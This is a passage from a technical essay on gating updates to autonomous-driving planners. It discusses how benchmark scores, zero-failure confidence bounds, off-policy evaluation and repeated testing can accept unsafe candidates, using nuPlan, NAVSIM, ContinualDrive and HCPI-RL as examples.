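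Track tests answer questions about the physical car. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) describes real-world driving as a source of feedback that is reliable but costly, risky and impossible to reproduce exactly. A gate that handles frequent updates can't repeat hundreds of track tests for each one. It makes sense to use track tests to check the simulator, for example by comparing real and simulated braking distances, and to confirm a few critical results.

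The evidence against relying on open-loop tests is strong. nuPlan is a benchmark that tests driving planners on recorded traffic from four cities. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) compared a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers with one that follows a simple car-following rule. The imitating planner scored higher in open loop, 0.90 to 0.30, but lower in closed loop with traffic that reacts to the car, 0.67 to 0.76. The reactive traffic used a similar car-following rule, which may have favoured the rule-based planner, but that planner also scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

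Better open-loop measures narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that simulates the car along one planned path for 4 seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, then scores the result for collisions, time to collision and progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for models that had also driven in closed loop in a simulator. Displacement error had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score across seven models, while the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

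That figure overstates how well NAVSIM tests safety. The closed-loop score deducts points for driving slowly. Progress was the best single predictor of that score, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. SafeDrive had the best collision and TTC results but came fifth of eight models in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for caution. Eight models is also a small sample.

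Some tests fall between open loop and closed loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, places the first version of NAVSIM near the open-loop end and the second closer to closed loop. The second version, by Cao and colleagues, tests the policy once on the original recording and again on computer-generated views from nearby positions, giving most weight to those closest to where the first plan ended. Across 83 planners, the two-stage scores accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage.

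These studies mostly compare planners of very different quality. A gate compares two versions of one planner, which may differ much less, so a gate that uses a measure that ranked the planners well in these studies could still accept the wrong update.

### How a combined score can hide a broken limit

nuPlan and NAVSIM each reduce a drive to a number between 0 and 1. With *T* for TTC, *R* for progress along the route, *S* for speed-limit compliance and *F* for comfort, the scores for one scenario are:

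- nuPlan = multipliers × (5T + 5R + 4S + 2F) / 16
- NAVSIM = multipliers × (5T + 5R + 2F) / 12

The multipliers cover the worst failures. In both benchmarks, hitting another road user or leaving the drivable area sets the whole score to zero. nuPlan also has multipliers for driving against traffic and for making hardly any progress. *CaRL* (2025), which trained a planner on these trade-offs, gives the same 5:5:4:2 weights for nuPlan.

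TTC is one of the weighted terms, so breaking its threshold lowers the score but doesn't fail the scenario. A drive that is perfect except for this still scores 0.69 in nuPlan and 0.58 in NAVSIM. NAVSIM's original score has no speed-limit term.

Suppose an incumbent and a candidate both get full marks for speed and comfort in nuPlan. The incumbent keeps a safe TTC in all 100 test scenarios but covers only 80% of the distance that the human driver covered, so it scores 0.94. The candidate covers the full distance but breaks the TTC threshold in 10 scenarios, and it scores 0.97. Because progress and TTC have equal weight, the candidate could break the threshold in almost 20 scenarios and still score higher.

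Ma and colleagues report a real case of this trade, between two separate models tested on the same 12,146 scenes.

| Model | Overall | No collision | Drivable area | TTC | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 88.0 | 99.0 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 81.4 |
| CARE-Drive | 88.8 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 84.0 |

CARE-Drive has a higher overall score than AutoVLA, although the difference is within the margin of error. It also breaks the TTC threshold in roughly 190 more scenes. If it had been an update to AutoVLA, a gate based only on the overall score would have accepted it.

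The thresholds inside these scores may also be far too loose for a gate. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), nuPlan gives full marks for any TTC above 0.95 seconds. In the van scenario, the candidate with a TTC of 2.5 seconds therefore gets the same TTC mark as the incumbent with 4 seconds. The winner of the first nuPlan challenge met even this threshold in only 92.5% of the scenarios with replayed traffic, with an overall score of 0.928.

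Some rules for assigning blame are reasonable in a benchmark but risky in a gate. Neither benchmark penalises a car when another vehicle hits it from behind, so a candidate that has learned to brake abruptly can cause such collisions without losing points for them. NAVSIM's second version ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. Cao and colleagues added this exception for cases such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but it would also excuse a candidate for following too closely wherever the recorded driver did.

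*nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a measure that is closer to a gate, the share of scenarios in which every core measure scores above 0.5. A good progress score can no longer compensate for a bad time-to-collision (TTC) score. But nuPlan's speed score falls gradually as the violation grows, so a car can exceed the speed limit somewhat and still score above 0.5. It is safer to calculate the gate's own limits from the benchmark's scenarios and recorded trajectories.

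### ContinualDrive's test of 24 updates

ContinualDrive, the November 2026 benchmark used earlier to illustrate pass-to-fail cases, provides the most direct evidence on how to judge driving updates. Li and colleagues treat one version of a planner as the policy in service, update it repeatedly and compare the updated versions with the original.

They used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Both receive the positions of road users and a map instead of camera images. Each planner trained on seven groups of nuPlan recordings in turn, with names such as "follow-lead" and "stationary". An eighth group, of high-speed driving, served only for testing. Four methods of updating were tried on each planner:

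- Full fine-tuning changes every weight.
- Adapters are small added modules, which train while the original weights stay fixed.
- Replay trains adapters on the new group together with 512 stored examples from each earlier group.
- Projection trains adapters but removes the parts of each adjustment most likely to disturb earlier groups.

Each combination of the two planners and four methods ran three times, making 24 core runs. One run used the main order, one used the same order with a different random seed, and one used the reverse order.

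The closed-loop test had 56 scenarios of 20 seconds, eight for each training group, plus eight for the high-speed group. Li and colleagues ran each scenario once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that react, and recorded the nuPlan score and a separate pass or fail. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, drive in the right direction, and cover at least 20% of the expert's distance. These criteria don't include TTC or the speed limit, so a gate for the car-following policy would have to add both.

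The verdict on each update is "better" if the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely above zero, "worse" if it lies entirely below, and "no detectable change" if it includes zero. The last verdict doesn't mean that the two versions are equally good, since a real loss may be too small for the test to detect.

The table shows the main runs with replayed traffic. The original PlanTF scored 0.528 and passed 32 of the 56 scenarios. The original Diffusion Planner scored 0.823 and passed 48.

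| Planner and update | Final score | Pass-to-fail | Fail-to-pass | Verdict on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 | 4 | Worse |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.378 | 12 | 4 | Worse |
| PlanTF, replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 | No detectable change |
| PlanTF, projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 | Worse |
| Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 | Worse |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 | Worse |
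| Diffusion Planner, replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 | No detectable change |
| Diffusion Planner, projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 | No detectable change |

No core run measurably improved on the original planner in closed loop. Judging the 24 runs on two measures in two kinds of traffic gave 96 verdicts, of which 38 were "worse", 58 were "no detectable change" and none was "better". Diffusion Planner might not have improved because it already did well and had little room to get better. That can't explain the result for PlanTF, which began with 24 failed scenarios and still lost more than it gained.

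Part of the damage came from learning the groups one after another. When Li and colleagues trained Diffusion Planner's adapters on all seven groups together, it scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. But no planner trained this way exceeded its original nuPlan score. In further runs with another kind of adapter, a few scored above the original, by at most 0.022 with replayed traffic and 0.035 with reactive traffic. These gains are too small to confirm with 56 scenarios.

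#### What an open-loop gate would have accepted

Li and colleagues also worked out which updates a gate would have accepted if it had looked only at displacement error. One version used 5,120 recorded samples, and another used 8-second plans from the start of the closed-loop scenarios. Both accepted an update if the updated planner's error was lower than the original planner's, without allowing for uncertainty.

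Each gate approved six of the 12 PlanTF runs, and together the gates approved seven different runs. All seven scored below the original planner on every closed-loop measure, and the drop was detectable in three of the runs. In the main run with replay, for example, the planned paths moved 1.5 metres closer to the human driver's on average, but the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

The open-loop gate became stricter when it required the whole confidence interval to show an improvement, approving two runs on 8-second error and none on a NAVSIM-style score. Open-loop error was also good at detecting collapse. When the closed-loop score of Diffusion Planner's adapters fell to 0.318, the error on recorded samples rose from 3.0 to 11.2 metres. An open-loop test can therefore rule out a collapsed candidate before the slower simulations start, but it should not be used to approve candidates.

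#### How far the results reach

The updates are simulated. Li and colleagues divided existing nuPlan recordings into groups, so the data didn't come from a fleet running the planner or arrive in the order of real events. They also trained the reference version of PlanTF themselves, on only three kinds of scenario. That version was never in service, and it passed only 32 of 56 scenarios, too few for a policy to be fit for service.

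The group names also describe the training data only loosely. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples are of the scenario type the group is named after. The "pickup-dropoff" training samples were all car-park scenes, but nearly all the group's test samples came from driving through pickup and drop-off areas.

The 56-scenario panel detects only large changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, the average score had to move by about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. When Li and colleagues tested the eight main runs on 630 scenarios, all eight scored lower than their original planners, including the two Diffusion Planner runs that had looked slightly better on the small panel. With replay, the score was 0.820, compared with 0.851 for the original. They give no confidence intervals for the larger panel.

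The study is therefore weak evidence that updates in general make driving worse, since a company could use better data and training methods. It is much stronger evidence that the same update can look good or bad depending on how a team measures it.

### Reporting rules as instructions for a gate

Li and colleagues propose seven rules for researchers who report on driving updates. Adapted to a gate, they become:

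1. **Let closed-loop results decide.** Use open-loop error to reject collapsed candidates early.
2. **Compare the candidate with the version in service and count the pass-to-fail cases.** Compare those counts with how much two training runs differ through chance alone.
3. **Test every version that might reach the road.** A good final version doesn't make the ones before it safe.
4. **Repeat the training with other random seeds and data orders** before trusting an update method.
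5. **Keep a group of scenarios out of training** and check it after every update.
6. **Record how the update was made**, including the amount of training data, the number of weights changed and any stored examples.
7. **Record what each scenario group contains**, and which of those situations the incumbent trained on.

When updates follow one another, the second rule should compare each candidate with an older approved version as well as the incumbent, because a series of losses too small to detect can add up to a large one. In PlanTF's main runs, much of the closed-loop loss came with the first update. None of the four methods showed a detectable change when measured from the version after that update. A gate that accepted the first update and made it the new incumbent would therefore have found little wrong with the rest.

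Differences between training runs with different random seeds help a team judge whether an update method is reliable, but they aren't a reason to pass a candidate that fails. Li and colleagues repeated 2,048 closed-loop evaluations of the original planners and found no change in any measure. If a candidate fails a scenario in a simulator that consistent, the failure comes from the parameters that would go into the vehicle, even if another training run would have failed a different scenario.

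The third rule matters because later training can hide damage. Training on the "stationary" group made Diffusion Planner's adapters collapse wherever the group came in the order. When the group came last, the final score was 0.318. In the reverse order, it came first, the next update largely repaired the damage, and the final score was 0.776. A team that tested only the final version from that run would have missed the collapse, although a fleet might have driven with the damaged version in the meantime.

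The high-speed group shows the value of the fifth rule. Replay protected Diffusion Planner well on the seven groups used in training, but its displacement error on high-speed driving rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that increase appeared at the first update, when the team also switched from averaged weights to the latest ones, so training isn't the only possible cause. Whatever the cause, the version under test had become worse at high-speed driving, and results from the training groups alone would not have shown it.

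### What the scenarios leave out

A gate can find a pass-to-fail case only if the scenario is in its test set. nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving exclude heavy rain and night, which would have reduced the quality of its automatic labels. A candidate could therefore lose all ability to drive in the dark without changing its nuPlan score. Scores also depend on location. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner only on Las Vegas data and tested it with reactive traffic. It scored 0.57 in Las Vegas and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

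Ordinary recordings contain mostly easy driving. On unfiltered data in the NAVSIM benchmark, a policy that simply held its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. NAVSIM therefore removes scenes that this policy handles well, which lowers the policy's score to 22%. It also removes scenes in which the human scored below 80%, mainly to exclude faulty labels. A safety gate that used this second filter could lose some of the most useful scenes, those in which a person drove badly or had no good option.

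Recordings also reflect how the incumbent or a human drove. If the incumbent always leaves a long gap, its logs contain many cut-ins but very few cases of a vehicle braking hard 20 metres ahead. A candidate that follows more closely will meet those cases more often. The team therefore has to generate them, for example by taking a recorded scene and varying the gap, the speeds and how hard the vehicle ahead brakes.

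No test set can include every combination of driving conditions. Six conditions such as rain, light, road curvature and traffic density, with five settings each, already give 15,625 combinations. Some faults occur only when several conditions are present at once. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, appeared only when the car had already stopped for a bus and the new predictions interacted with the older rule about making way. Testing each of these separately could have missed the fault.

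### What the simulator gets wrong

Even the right scenario can give the wrong result if the simulator is unrealistic. nuPlan's replayed vehicles can't respond to the car, so if the candidate brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it. CaRL notes that even a stationary car can be hit this way. nuPlan's reactive vehicles avoid many of these false collisions, but they follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed by a fixed rule, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Vehicles that always brake in time could also hide a candidate's tendency to merge too closely. Testing with both kinds of traffic, as Li and colleagues did, at least shows when a result depends on which kind is used.

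nuPlan also gives the planner accurate positions for other road users. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added random errors to those positions and sizes, the imitating planner's score with reactive traffic fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. But the errors affected road users that the system had already detected, so the test says nothing about a motorcycle that the sensors miss completely.

An inaccurate model of the car can make the gate miss a fault. Suppose the car-following candidate approaches a stationary queue at 30 metres per second and starts braking 105 metres away. If the simulator always allows braking of 6 m/s², the car stops with 30 metres to spare and its TTC never falls below about 3.2 seconds, so it passes the 3-second limit. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the same car hits the queue at almost 8 metres per second. An incumbent that starts braking at 130 metres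 stops in both cases. The gate would have recorded no pass-to-fail case because the simulator did not include the wet road, where only the candidate crashes.

More runs on the same dry road wouldn't reveal this fault. The team has to add reduced grip to the simulator, check the simulator against braking tests on a wet track, and run both versions again. Until then, the results support using the candidate only on dry roads, and the gate should refuse it for an operational design domain that includes wet roads.

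## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough

A gate tests a candidate in a limited number of scenarios, but its decision applies to all the driving the candidate will do afterwards, so a good test result can be due to luck even with a perfect simulator.

### Two separate questions

The gate has to test both whether the candidate stays within the absolute limits and whether it is at least as good as the incumbent, because a candidate can pass either test and fail the other.

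Suppose the car-following incumbent lets time to collision (TTC) fall below the 3-second limit in one of every 50 cut-ins. A gate that only compared versions would accept a candidate that does the same, because it is no worse. Conversely, a candidate can meet the limit in every test but with a much smaller margin than the incumbent's.

The update in the earlier example fixes 40 scenarios and breaks 25. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the update is better on average, but it doesn't make any of the 25 new failures acceptable.

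The two questions also need different statistics. Margins are more useful than violation rates for comparing versions, because violations are rare and comparing their rates directly takes very many tests. A team would need about 18,500 separate scenarios for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the violation rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the candidate violates a limit in a fraction *p* of all scenarios. The chance that it gets through *n* independent scenarios without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

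(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 clean scenarios, the bound is 3 / 3,000, or 1 in 1,000 (the exact figure is 0.0998%). This is a 95% confidence bound, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the candidate has a 95% chance of being safe.

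The same formula is common in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients and might otherwise conclude there is no risk.

Whether the bound is low enough depends on what the gate counts as a violation. If 1,000 cars each meet ten cut-ins a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows ten violations a day across the fleet. That may be tolerable if a violation is a time to collision slightly below 3 seconds, but not if it is a collision. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million scenarios without a violation. A panel of 56 scenarios, the size ContinualDrive used, could produce no violations even if the true rate were 5%.

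The bound is also a poor way to compare two versions. If the incumbent has 3,000 clean scenarios and the candidate has 300, their bounds are 0.1% and 1%, and the whole difference comes from the amount of testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule for comparisons may mix methods and get incoherent results.

Counting earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with the confidence that assessors already had in a vehicle's failure rate. If that confidence was high, the remaining testing may become feasible. After an update, though, the earlier confidence applies to the old parameters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites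 work that counts safe driving before a software change as evidence for the new version, by assuming that the change was an improvement. Assessors can't simply assume this when gating an update, because the gate is meant to test whether it is true.

### When scenarios are selected or correlated

The bound of 3/n requires scenarios that are independent and representative of the driving to come. Test sets are often neither.

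Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 clean scenarios had a wet road, while 10% of real driving does. Those 30 scenarios are consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5% on wet roads. Wet driving could therefore add almost 1 violation per 100 scenarios to the overall rate, about ten times the bound calculated from all 3,000 scenarios. Sampling in proportion to real driving, or calculating a separate bound for each important condition, addresses this problem.

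Teams also choose difficult scenarios on purpose, which is a sensible way to find faults. But the failure rate on those scenarios may be higher or lower than the rate on the road. A candidate may do well on scenarios that were hard for the incumbent because it trained on similar ones, yet have weaknesses that those scenarios don't test.

Correlated tests give weaker evidence because they partly repeat one another. A team might create 3,000 scenarios by varying 100 recordings in 30 ways each. If the variants of each recording always pass or fail together, the team effectively has 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

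*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models a milder form of dependence, in which the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. When failures cluster, long stretches without a failure are more common at the same overall failure rate. For example, if 90% of failures are followed by another, 3,000 clean runs in a row are only evidence that the overall rate is below about 1 in 100.

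### Judging a candidate from the incumbent's drives

All this assumes that the candidate can drive the test scenarios, but sometimes the only evidence is a log of the incumbent's driving. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a way to decide from such logs whether a new policy is good enough to use. It builds on a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which shows how to calculate a lower bound on a policy's expected score without running the policy.

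The method scores each recorded drive by its return, the sum of the drive's rewards and penalties. It then gives more weight to drives that the candidate policy would have been more likely to produce.

Suppose a log contains 100 cut-ins, and the incumbent chooses partly at random when to brake. It braked late in 20 of them, with an average return of 0.5, and early in 80, with an average return of 0.8. Its overall average is 0.74. The candidate would brake late 60% of the time instead of 20%, so each late-braking drive gets a weight of 60/20 = 3. Each early-braking drive gets 40/80 = 0.5. The estimate for the candidate is

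(20 × 3 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.62

Importance sampling uses drives recorded under the incumbent policy to evaluate a candidate that has never driven, and here the candidate looks worse than the incumbent. For each decision in a drive, the method divides the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action by the incumbent's. It then multiplies these ratios together to get the drive's weight.

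Reweighting the log works only if the incumbent policy acts with some randomness. If it always braked early, the log would contain no late braking to reweight. Many production policies have little or no randomness, and adding some to the braking of cars on public roads would be hard to justify.

An estimate of 0.62 could also be due to luck, so Thomas and colleagues calculate a lower bound and accept a policy only if the bound reaches a chosen standard. They compare three ways to calculate the bound. A concentration inequality makes no extra assumptions but needs a lot of data. A t-test assumes that the average return follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. It needs the least data, but its error rate can exceed the permitted level.

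In tests on a grid puzzle, a simulated car climbing a hill and an advertising problem, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. The bootstrap could identify improvements from as few as 50 recorded runs. Even the strictest version assumes that the environment doesn't change, which is less likely to hold for a car entering its first winter than for a grid puzzle.

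### A driving planner that gates its own updates

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, applied the method to a motorway planner called HCPI-RL, short for high-confidence policy improvement reinforcement learning. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy drives 39 simulated trajectories. A third go into a training set and the rest into a test set.
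2. Training on the first set produces a candidate. The training algorithm is based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that discourages large changes in one step.
3. The planner multiplies the return of each test drive by its importance weight.
4. It draws 2,000 random resamples of these weighted returns, each as large as the original set and with repeats allowed, and averages each one. At the default confidence of 90%, the lower bound is roughly the value that 10% of the averages fall below, with corrections for bias and skew.
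5. If the bound is higher than the current policy's average return on the same drives, the candidate replaces it and the planner discards both data sets. Otherwise the current policy stays, drives another 39 trajectories and adds them to the sets.

The last step treats the current policy's average as exact, although it comes from the same small sample. Calculating a bound on the difference between the two policies would be more careful.

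Hu and colleagues compared the finished planner with ordinary PPO, which has no acceptance rule, and with a planner that follows fixed rules for spacing and lane changes. A test drive counted as a success if the car avoided a collision and, on the congested motorway, also covered 1,000 metres. The success rates come from 100 test drives per scenario.

| Simulated scenario | Return compared with PPO | Success compared with PPO | Success compared with fixed rules |
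|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cuts in from 15 m ahead | +44.7% | +20 points | +73 points |
| Vehicle 10 m ahead brakes at 8 m/s² | +108.2% | Equal | +100 points |
| Congested three-lane motorway | +64.4% | +21 points | +10 points |

HCPI-RL had no collisions in the two emergency scenarios. By the zero-failure bound, 100 drives without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of about 3%, and the bound applies only to those two scenarios. Raising the confidence level from 70% to 90% led to fewer accepted updates and steadier progress. These are good results for a planner, but they mostly measure how well the final policy performs and provide little evidence of how often the gate accepted a worse policy.

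#### What the total reward can hide

HCPI-RL accepts or rejects a candidate based on its total return, which combines speed, comfort, following distance and collisions. At each step, the reward includes 1.5 times the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the speed limit. Being close to the vehicle in front subtracts up to 0.5, as does being close to the one behind. Hu and colleagues say this penalty shrinks exponentially as time headway grows, but their printed formula lacks the minus sign. A collision subtracts 20, and the reward has no term for time to collision (TTC).

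A candidate that averages 27.5 m/s instead of 25 m/s on a road with a limit of 120 km/h gains about 0.11 in reward per step. With the exponential penalty as described, it could cut its headway to the vehicle in front from 2 seconds to just over 1 second and still receive more reward than before. About 180 steps of faster driving would also offset the penalty for one collision, before discounting.

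This trade-off appears in the paper's results. Early in training, the comfort and risk scores got worse while the total return rose, which Hu and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving for efficiency. Both scores recovered later. If those early versions had been on the road, the acceptance rule would have put a riskier policy into service as an improvement. The finished planner also scored worse on risk and comfort than the fixed rules in the emergency scenarios, though it crashed much less. On the congested motorway, it drove 31% faster than the fixed rules and changed lanes 3.5 times as often.

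The statistics would work just as well on a separate return for each limit. For the car-following policy, a gate could calculate separate lower bounds on the TTC and speed margins and require both to pass. A bound on an average margin still wouldn't rule out individual violations, so the gate would also need the absolute test.

### When importance weights explode

The weight for a whole drive is a product, and products of many numbers slightly above or below 1 soon become extreme. If the candidate is 1.05 times as likely as the incumbent to choose the recorded action at every step, then after 200 steps the weight is

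1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

At ten decisions per second, a car makes 200 decisions in only 20 seconds of driving. If the ratio is 0.95 for each decision, the drive's weight is about 1 in 28,000, so it has almost no effect on the estimate.

Suppose 26 test drives include one with a weight of 17,000 and a return of 0.5, and the others have weights near zero. The estimated return is then about 330, although the highest possible return is 1. About 36% of bootstrap resamples leave out the one heavy drive, so the lower bound stays near zero and the gate rejects the candidate. Very large weights therefore often cause the gate to reject every candidate, including good ones.

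Drives missing from the log can also cause a wrong acceptance. Suppose the candidate would crash in a situation that the incumbent has always handled, so the log contains no such crash. A missing drive contributes zero to the estimate. Thomas and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1, so zero is the worst possible score and the omission can't make the candidate look better than it is. HCPI-RL scales them from −1 to 1, so zero is a middling score and the omission can hide how bad the candidate is. Resampling doesn't help, because it can only repeat drives already in the log.

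PPO's limit on large changes is far too loose to prevent this. In HCPI-RL, training stops rewarding a change once the ratio at a step moves outside 0.8 to 1.2, but a ratio of 1.2 at each of 200 steps multiplies to more than a million billion. Capping the largest weighted returns, as Thomas and colleagues do in their concentration inequality, keeps the bound valid when returns can't be negative, but leads to more refusals. Shorter recordings also help. The runs in their grid puzzle lasted at most ten steps, and a ratio of 1.05 at each of ten steps multiplies to only 1.6.

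If a good closed-loop simulator is available, the gate can avoid the problem by running the candidate policy in it and bootstrapping the unweighted results. The HCPI-RL experiments used a simulator for both training and testing, so this option was available to them. Importance weighting makes most sense when the simulator is poor and the logs come from real traffic.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

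Another approach is to keep an older policy on board and use the learned one only where there is good evidence that it is better. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed this for a simulated two-lane roundabout in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. The learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

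*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea into a system called DCARL, which learns from data collected while driving, without long pre-training. The team claims to guarantee that more training never worsens performance and that DCARL performs at least as well as the default policy at every stage. They tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

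A guarantee like this depends on sound confidence estimates. The 2021 version calculated confidence from recorded training data using the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, a form of the central limit theorem that applies to large numbers of independent samples from one unchanging source. Moments from the same drive aren't independent, traffic changes, and the rare situations in which the default policy struggles usually have the fewest samples. A demonstration on a real car shows that the system can work, but it can't confirm that the guarantee always holds.

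The guarantee is also relative to the default policy. If the default lets time to collision fall to 2.5 seconds, a system that matches it still fails the 3-second limit.

An overlapping group published a related method whose switching rule is easier to follow. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train ten networks on different random subsets of the data. Each network predicts how well an action will turn out. The car uses the learned action only if three conditions hold:

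- The average prediction for it is at least as good as for the baseline's action.
- A large enough share of the networks prefer it.
- Both actions have come up often enough in training.

If the evidence is not strong enough, the baseline drives. In one example, the learned policy would have continued through a junction, but the networks gave conflicting outputs and had no training data for that choice. The car braked and avoided a possible collision with a turning vehicle.

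Each version attempted 1,000 left turns across traffic at a simulated junction without lights. Success rose from 67.2% to 94.8% with training, and the combined system did better than the baseline at every stage tested. Without the fallback, the learned policy did worse than the baseline for roughly the first 120,000 training steps.

However, "better" here means more completed turns. A collision and an overly long stop both count as failures and earn a reward of zero, so an update that replaced ten long stops with ten collisions would have the same score. Even the final version failed in about 52 of 1,000 attempts. A safety gate would need to count collisions separately.

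Later systems have mostly refined when to hand over control. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) switches between a policy learned from human guidance and one that keeps improving by itself. The paper derives an upper bound on the cumulative probability of failure while a person supervises training. The bound depends on how often the person acts unsafely or fails to step in, and it loosens quickly as these mistakes become more likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 0.1% chance of each mistake puts the bound above 20%. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the limits on the policy's actions according to the estimated current risk.

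*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands control to an expert when predicted danger exceeds a threshold. The threshold is lower in unfamiliar situations. The system then trains on what the expert did. Training also penalises predicted danger, but a finished version would still have to pass a safety gate.

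### Testing one candidate after another

A 90% confidence level limits the chance of error in one decision, but an adaptive policy needs many decisions, and the chance of at least one error grows with each. If inferior candidates each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| Inferior candidates tested | Chance that at least one passes |
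|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds was at most twice the error rate for a single round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to *k* times the single-round rate. With a 10% error rate per round, the corrected bound reaches 100% after ten rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

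The share of accepted updates that are better than the incumbent can be lower than the confidence level. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are worse than the incumbent and 20 are better. If the gate passes 10% of the worse ones and half of the better ones, it accepts eight worse updates and ten better ones, so eight of the 18 accepted updates are worse than the incumbent. This proportion rises as the training process produces fewer good candidates.

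The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the planned tests. To keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance at 10% over 20 candidates, the gate allows 0.5% for each. The zero-failure test then needs only about 2.3 times as many scenarios. Showing a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,300 clean scenarios at 90% confidence and 5,300 at 99.5%.

If the number of updates isn't known in advance, the gate can allow a 5% chance of wrongly approving the first candidate and halve that allowance for each later one. The total chance then never exceeds 10%, but the twentieth candidate needs about 16,200 clean scenarios. Sending fewer and better candidates to the gate reduces the testing needed under either scheme.

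The chance of error also grows if a team reruns a refused candidate on new random scenarios until it passes, because each attempt could pass by luck. HCPI-RL does something similar when it tests a new candidate after every 39 drives until one is accepted. Its tests overlap, so the chance of error grows more slowly than in the table.

### Reusing the test scenarios

Using the same scenarios for every candidate causes a further problem if their results influence the next candidate. Suppose a policy violates the TTC limit in 1 of every 500 situations, and a test of 3,000 scenarios produces six violations. Engineers adjust the policy until all six scenarios pass. The next run has no violations, so the 3/n formula gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. But if the adjustments work only for those six situations, the rate on the road is still about 1 in 500. The formula no longer applies because the engineers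 used the test results to build the candidate.

Thomas and colleagues avoid this within each round by using a fifth of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest for a single safety test. Between rounds, one version of their algorithm discards the test data whenever a policy is accepted, and another keeps them. They recommend keeping the data because the benefit of a growing test set outweighs the small bias it introduces. That is reasonable for their algorithm, where old test results affect later candidates only through the choice of which policy collects new data, but not for engineers who look through every failed scenario.

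One solution is to draw new scenarios for every decision, which is practical if a generator can supply them. Another is to tell the developers only whether each candidate passed. If they stop at the first pass and learn nothing else about the test, the twentieth candidate is the one they would have built after any 19 refusals, whatever the scenarios contain. Allowing a 0.5% chance of error for each of the 20 candidates therefore still limits the overall chance of error to 10%, even on a single test set.

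Withholding failures makes them harder for developers to fix, but developers can use a separate development set for most of this work. If a failure in the gate's set is too important to withhold, the team can release it and then replace the whole set. Replacing only the failed scenarios would leave the ones that a very similar policy has just passed, so the next candidate would face an easier test.

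## Proving a range of parameters safe in advance

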